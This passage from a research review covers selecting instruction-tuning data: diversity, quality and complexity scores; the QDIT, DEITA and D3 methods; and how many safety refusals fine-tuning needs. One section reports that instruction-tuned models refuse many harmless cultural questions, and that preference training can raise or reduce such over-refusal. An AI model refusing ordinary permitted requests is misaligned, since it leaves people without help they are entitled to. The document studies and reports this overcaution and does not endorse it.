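Even the best result was well above the 5.5% rate before tuning. The 1,000 examples may have been too diluted, since they made up only about 2% of the mixture. Qi and colleagues instead suggest that a few refusals may not replace the original model's more elaborate safety training, which used human feedback. The repair experiments by Guo and colleagues had better results with far fewer examples, perhaps because the models were trained on them after the harmless data. But the models and methods also differed, so the order may not be the reason.

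### How varied must the safety examples be?

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared ways of choosing safety examples. The harmfulness measure was 7.8% with 500 examples chosen to cover many categories of harm and to contain clear refusals, 8.7% with 500 chosen at random, and an estimated 58% with none. The gap between the two selection methods is about the size of the margins of error (0.9 points), so including safety examples mattered far more than how the researchers chose them. Careful selection seems more worthwhile for smaller sets. With only 50 to 100 examples, focusing on clear refusals reduced successful attacks by up to 5–9%.

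*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that training on 500 random examples, repeated over 50 passes, brought a model within 3% of one trained on the full set. Because a random sample can be quite varied, the 500 probably covered many kinds of harm, so the result supports training on a small set more than it supports training on a narrow one. The experiment also used guardrail models, which judge whether text is safe and don't answer users themselves.

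The phrasing of safety examples also matters. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), it complied with harmful instructions more often than when they trained it on the same requests written as instructions. An even mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. Safety data that covers every category of harm can therefore still leave a model complying with some harmful requests if all the examples have the same form.

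*STAR-1* (2025) applies similar ideas to models that reason before answering. It selects about 1,000 examples from a pool of 41,000, with all eight harm categories represented.

### Needless refusals in newer models

Newer models also refuse harmless requests. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about culture in 16 countries. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the ordinary ones. Base models and those with only supervised fine-tuning refused almost none. In two model families, the gap between the two refusal rates grew after preference training and again after training with rewards.

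Preference training can also reduce needless refusals. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, describes it as crucial for this purpose in *Command A* (2025), while supervised fine-tuning was more efficient at making the model safe. The company separated examples the model should refuse from those it should answer so that it could adjust the balance between them. The effect of preference training probably depends on which answers the preferences favour.

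*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's move from a simple choice between answering and refusing to training based on whether the answer is safe. A model trained this way can give the harmless part of what a user wants. In a comparison that changed only the safety training, this method made the model more helpful without making it less safe.

### WizardLM's "sorry" rule

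WizardLM's filter discards a rewritten instruction if the answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words. None of these experiments compared models trained with and without this rule, so its effect on refusals can only be inferred.

The rule would discard one of the safety answers that Bianchi and colleagues published, a refusal to explain how to break into a house, because it begins "I'm sorry" and has only 48 words. It would keep another, which declines to list insults but doesn't contain the word "sorry". GPT-3.5 wrote both of these answers as well as WizardLM's, so the rule probably removed some refusals from WizardLM's data but not all.

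Filtering out refusals doesn't replace them with harmful answers, because the filter removes the rewritten instruction along with its response. The likely harm is that the model sees fewer refusals in training. WizardLM's instructions were rewritten from Alpaca's, few of which are dangerous, so the filter may remove only a small number of refusals. But small numbers can matter, as 500 safety examples among 20,000 made a clear difference to LLaMA. The same proportion of WizardLM's 70,000 training examples would be about 1,750.

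The rule also removes short, apologetic admissions of ignorance. Without them, a model would presumably guess more, since "I don't know" labels reduced guessing in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

The order of training may matter when restoring both kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models in separate stages to decline harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer. When the safety stage came first, the models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. When it came second, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept most of their earlier abilities.

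## When only some examples can be kept, what should decide: diversity, quality or complexity?

No single property should decide. The most successful methods take highly rated examples but skip those that resemble ones already chosen. Their advantage is clearest when the pool is small and a judge model compares the results. With pools of around a million examples, many scoring methods have done no better than random selection. Few studies of these methods tested truthfulness, and safety was not among their main tests.

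### How does each property become a score?

Most measures of diversity use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings indicates how different the examples are. To measure quality, developers often use a judge model or a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer.

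| Property | Score | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Distance to the nearest example already chosen | Garbled text is far from everything else |
| Diversity | Number of topics or tags covered | One example of a topic may be too few to learn from |
| Quality | Rating by a judge or reward model | Extra detail can raise the rating of a false answer |
| Complexity | Number of constraints or tags in the request | Ten easy constraints count for more than one hard problem |
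| Complexity | Difficulty for the model | A wrong answer can look difficult |

Yang and colleagues (2025) designed NovelSum to score a whole collection by the distances between its examples, giving more weight to close neighbours and crowded regions.

A common measure of difficulty is instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares how surprising the answer is with and without the request:

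$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{perplexity of the answer, given the request}}{\text{perplexity of the answer alone}}$$

If the request lowers an answer's perplexity from 20 to 4, the IFD is 0.2, and the example counts as easy. If the answer has nothing to do with the request, its perplexity may stay at 20, so the IFD is 1 and a useless example ranks among the hardest.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to how much an example helps a model with other requests. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* ranked examples by difficulty (IFD) and by how much each one, placed in the prompt, helped a model with related requests. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 10.1% of their examples on GPT4-Alpaca and 14.4% on WizardLM's data, where chance would give 10%. The paper's abstract describes the relationship as negative, but the reported correlations are positive (0.39 and 0.26).

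Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026) measure whether an answer fits only its own request in *Task-Specificity Score*. They divide the answer's probability under the real request by its average probability under other plausible requests for the same input, then take the natural logarithm. If those probabilities are 0.30 and 0.03, the score is 2.3. A low score means the answer would suit many requests, so a model learns little from the example about following this one.

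### A selection by hand

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, introduced QDIT, a method that combines quality and diversity. It adds one example at a time, always taking the example $a$ with the highest

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(a) + \alpha\,q(a)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the quality rating and $g(a)$ is the gain in coverage from adding the example. To calculate coverage, the software matches each example in the pool to the most similar chosen example and adds up the similarities. With $\alpha = 1$ only quality counts, and with $\alpha = 0$ only coverage does.

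Suppose a developer can keep three of the six examples below. All the numbers are invented. The poems have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the two programming examples 0.8, and every other pair 0. Coverage is divided by six to put it on the same scale as quality.

| Request | Quality | Gain if chosen first | Gain after the autumn poem | Gain after the autumn poem and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
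| Write a poem about autumn | 0.95 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Write a poem about winter | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Write a poem about spring | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fix this Python loop | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
| Fix this JavaScript loop | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Translate this into French | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the autumn poem is chosen first. The Python example is second because it then scores 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.42, more than the winter poem's 0.37. The winter poem still scores 0.37 in the next round and takes the third and last place, ahead of JavaScript (0.24) and French (0.22). With $\alpha = 0.1$, French takes the last place instead, scoring 0.18 to the winter poem's 0.11.

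| Weight on quality ($\alpha$) | Examples kept | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three poems | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | Two poems, Python | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | One poem, Python, French | 0.62 | 0.93 |

If the French example has a low rating because it contains a mistranslation, the most diverse selection includes an incorrect answer. A developer who needs translation examples would do better to correct it than to keep the example unchanged or drop it.

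### QDIT on average and at its worst

Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on selections from five pools and had Claude 2 compare each model with one trained on all of Alpaca. To calculate the winning score, they subtracted losses from wins, divided the result by the number of comparisons and added 1, so a score of 1 means a draw. They measured worst-case performance on the 10% of prompts whose answers a reward model rated lowest.

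| Pool (examples kept) | Average: random / quality / QDIT | Worst 10%: random / quality / QDIT |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (10,000) | 1.14 / 1.22 / 1.23 | 1.07 / 1.18 / 1.28 |
| LMSYS-Chat (10,000) | 1.11 / 1.20 / 1.22 | 1.06 / 1.05 / 1.15 |
| Mixed (10,000) | 0.90 / 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Alpaca (3,000) | 0.93 / 0.92 / 1.03 | 0.93 / 0.87 / 0.92 |
| Dolly (1,000) | 0.64 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.68 / 0.74 |

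QDIT had the best average on all five pools, but on UltraChat its lead over quality alone was only 0.002. On the hardest prompts, its benefit was larger on three pools and absent on the other two. The reward model's scores for the worst answers rose on all five pools, but this is weaker evidence because the software had apparently used the same reward model to choose the training data on four of them.

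The researchers suggest that a diverse selection is more likely to contain an example similar to each test request. One test request was for help with a short video. The nearest example in QDIT's selection was about making a video on nutrition, while the nearest in the quality-only selection was unrelated.

### DEITA tests each property separately

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested complexity, quality and diversity separately before combining them in a method called DEITA. They chose 6,000 examples from either a strong pool of 300,000 (WizardLM's data, UltraChat and ShareGPT) or a weaker pool of 100,000 (Alpaca, Dolly, Open Assistant and Flan 2022). They trained LLaMA-13B on them and scored it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10.

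| Examples chosen by | Strong pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Most tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Longest answer | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

To build the complexity score, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 Alpaca requests five times, making it harder each time, and then rank all six versions together. They then trained a small model to predict the scores. They built the quality score the same way from improved answers. Comparing versions side by side matters because ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time.

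The quality score made more difference in the weaker pool, which had more bad answers to avoid, but choosing the longest answers worked almost as well there. Selecting for high perplexity gave very poor results because it mostly picked examples with very short answers.

The full method multiplies each example's quality score by its complexity score, ranks the examples by the result, and works down the list, skipping any that are too similar to those already chosen. In the toy pool, a poem with quality 0.95 and complexity 0.2 would score 0.19, while a Python example with quality 0.60 and complexity 0.8 would score 0.48. The rule printed in the paper keeps an example if its "distance" from the nearest chosen one is below 0.9. That would favour near-duplicates, so the rule makes sense only if the number is a similarity.

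LLaMA-13B scored 6.46 on MT-Bench when trained on DEITA's 6,000 examples, compared with 5.84 when trained on 6,000 random ones. The WizardLM model, trained on 70,000 examples, scored 6.35. About 3,000 selected examples did as well as the full pool of 300,000. Scores eventually fell as the selection grew, presumably because the best examples had already been included.

Bukharin and colleagues tried a similar rule that skips close matches. Its average performance was slightly worse than QDIT's, but its worst-case performance was often much worse. Removing near-duplicates doesn't ensure that a selection covers every kind of request.

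### D3 adds a check on the answer

*D3* (2025) combines diversity, difficulty and dependability. Its difficulty score tries to separate tokens that the model gets wrong from tokens where many choices would be acceptable. For the token at position $t$, it is

$$\sigma(L_t)\,\max\!\left(1-\frac{H_t}{(\log V)^{\beta}},\,0\right)$$

$L_t$ is the token's loss, which $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. $H_t$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\beta$ is a setting. The first word of a poem could be almost anything, so its entropy is high and its score is low. If the model gives "Sydney" a very high probability and the label is "Canberra", the score is high.

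The difficulty score is just as high when the model correctly predicts "Canberra" and the label is "Sydney". D3 therefore has a teacher model assess whether each answer is fluent, accurate and clear, and uses the probability of a favourable verdict as the dependability score. It then repeatedly selects the example with the highest product of distance, difficulty and dependability.

The table shows winning scores for Llama-2-7B trained on 5% of each collection, compared with the same model trained on all of it.

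| Selection | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Highest IFD | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| D3 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| D3 without diversity | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| D3 without difficulty | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| D3 without dependability | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Without its diversity criterion, D3 did worse than random selection on all three collections. Removing the dependability check hurt results most on Alpaca, which has the weakest answers. These results are based on judge models' preferences, so they don't show whether the check reduced false statements. Difficulty scores could also favour examples containing facts the base model hasn't learned, and such examples increased hallucination in other experiments.

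### Diversity of requests or of answers?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared diversity of topics, tags and tokens in both requests and answers. They had one Llama-based model write new answers to 117,000 requests so that quality would vary less. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sets of equal size that differed in diversity. The table gives the fitted change in a judge's score (out of 100) between the least and most diverse sets.

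| Diversity of | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in requests | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Tags in requests | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in requests | −5.5 | −1.8 |
| Topics in answers | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Tags in answers | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in answers | +5.4 | +10.1 |

The token measure ignores very common tokens, as well as very rare ones, which are often names or typing errors. Varied tokens in the answers helped most, perhaps because the loss is computed on answers. The effect remained when the researchers held the training answers to about 500 tokens each, so answer length in the training data doesn't explain it.

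The judge's bias might explain the higher scores. The model that wrote the training answers also judged the results, although the researchers report that other judges agreed. In the 2023 comparison of twelve collections, win rates also correlated strongly with the number of unique tokens in a model's outputs. Training on answers with a wider vocabulary could raise scores in the same way without making the answers more accurate.

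### Do random or longest answers work as well?

*Long Is More for Alignment* tested the simple rule of keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest answers. Llama-2-7B trained on the longest Alpaca answers won 46.3% of comparisons against the same model trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples, and lost 28.3%. ChatGPT had scored most of these long answers only 3.5 out of 5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them. Human evaluators, who were told to ignore length, also preferred the model trained on long answers to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 comparisons.

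The researchers also made the competing models write longer answers, and judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. But length wasn't always the best criterion. On WizardLM's data, training on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 4.3%, against 4.1% for the 1,000 longest.

These selections came from pools of at most 70,000 examples. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, chose 10,000 examples from two much larger pools, OpenHermes (about a million) and WildChat (about 440,000 English conversations). They compared each selection method with five random draws. DiverseEvol selects examples unlike those already chosen, while ZIP selects sets of text with little repetition. The scores are averages over tests of reasoning, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

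| Selection | Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| Highest IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Length, within clusters | 56.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| All examples | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

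No method was reliably better than random selection. Some of the small leads may be real, because the significance test apparently pooled scores from tasks with very different averages and could easily miss a gain of one point. Even so, a gain that small may not justify the effort, since DiverseEvol, for example, took five to seven days on eight processors.

Choosing examples by length clearly helped Llama-3 but not Qwen2. The selection method also grouped similar examples into clusters and took some from each, so this wasn't a test of length alone.

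Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality. Their evidence that diversity helps is stronger than their evidence that quality matters less. Taking examples from every cluster raised one method's average score on Llama-3 from 47.6 to 52.5. But that method judged "quality" by how surprising the examples were to the model, and the others used difficulty, influence or the model's own ratings. None had a stronger model or a person check the answers.

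*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) used pools of nearly six million examples and selected up to 2.5 million. Many earlier methods did worse than random selection, and their performance fell as the pool grew. The main exception was RDS+, which compares examples by their embeddings.

A later method, described in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), improved on RDS+. It chose 70,000 examples from two million, and a model trained on them scored 0.7 points above one trained on everything, while RDS+ scored about 0.7 below. Selection can therefore work at this scale, but its main benefit is that training takes less compute.

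### The answer's share of the text

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested an even simpler measure, the response ratio, which is the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt. They compared it with total length, the rarity of the answer's words, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. They didn't test judge ratings or difficulty scores.

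For each measure, the researchers sorted examples from Natural Instructions or Flan into low, middle and high groups with equal numbers of tokens, then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each group. The response ratio was the most consistent predictor of low perplexity on new examples. Judge scores showed the same tendency, but their margins of error overlapped heavily, and the researchers trained each model with only one random seed.

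Similarity in meaning between prompt and answer looked useful partly because it overlapped with the response ratio. On Flan, the middle group for similarity did best at first, and it contained 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios. When the researchers removed those examples and regrouped the rest, the middle group lost its advantage. Removing the examples whose prompts and answers were most similar barely changed the results for the response ratio.

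Much of this probably comes from counting both prompt and answer tokens toward the budget. An example with 900 prompt tokens and 100 answer tokens uses as much of the budget as one with 500 of each, but the second supplies five times as many tokens to learn from. The ratio of answer to prompt tokens varies a great deal in Flan, but it may be less useful for choosing among conversations in which nearly every answer is long.

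### Why do the findings conflict?

A flawed score can do more harm when the pool is larger. Suppose 1% of examples wrongly receive top scores. In a pool of 52,000, those 520 examples would fill a fifth of a selection of 2,600. In a pool of a million, there would be 10,000 of them, enough to fill a selection of 10,000. Random selection avoids this problem and roughly preserves the original mix of tasks.

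The contents of the pool matter too. High-IFD examples from DEITA's weaker pool gave an MT-Bench score of 2.46, half the score from random selection. On GPT4-Alpaca, where the answers are more consistent, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that IFD beat DEITA in judge comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B (1.20 to 1.08). DEITA scored higher on BBH (40.9 to 35.5), so the best method depended on the test even within one pool.

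When the budget is a set number of examples, a method that selects longer examples trains the model on more tokens. WildChat examples average 1,142 tokens and OpenHermes examples 354, so 10,000 WildChat examples contain about 11.4 million tokens, and 10,000 OpenHermes examples about 3.5 million. A fair comparison would also match the number of answer tokens.

Using a judge model can also reverse a ranking. On Alpaca, the judge gave QDIT's model a winning score of 1.03 and the model trained on random examples 0.93. On six benchmarks with fixed answers, random selection averaged 52.2 and QDIT 51.4. Neither result is wrong, but a developer who cares about accuracy should give more weight to the benchmark result.

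### How many studies measured accuracy or safety?

The papers that introduced FiNE and NOVA, two selection methods designed partly to reduce hallucination, tested for it. Most research on selection doesn't. Of nine other studies published between 2023 and 2026, only the DEITA paper, *Long Is More for Alignment* and *Task-Specificity Score* included a test of truthfulness. The other six, including those on QDIT and D3, relied on judges, perplexity, or tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

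DEITA's results on TruthfulQA were mixed.

| Base model | Random 10,000 | DEITA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.8 | 54.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.6 | 59.8 (6,000 examples) |

Kadasi and colleagues use the sum of four benchmark scores as their main result, so gains on other benchmarks could hide a fall in truthfulness. *Long Is More for Alignment* also emphasises an average, and states that it did not explore safety. None of the nine studies has a safety benchmark among its main tests. The reward model used in QDIT was trained on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, but its single score can't separate the two.

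Selection could easily affect safety. If 1,000 of 50,000 examples are refusals, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20, probably too few to teach a base model when to refuse. Keeping only the longest answers might remove all the refusals, along with brief admissions of ignorance. A developer could instead reserve places for refusals and admissions of ignorance before ranking the other examples.
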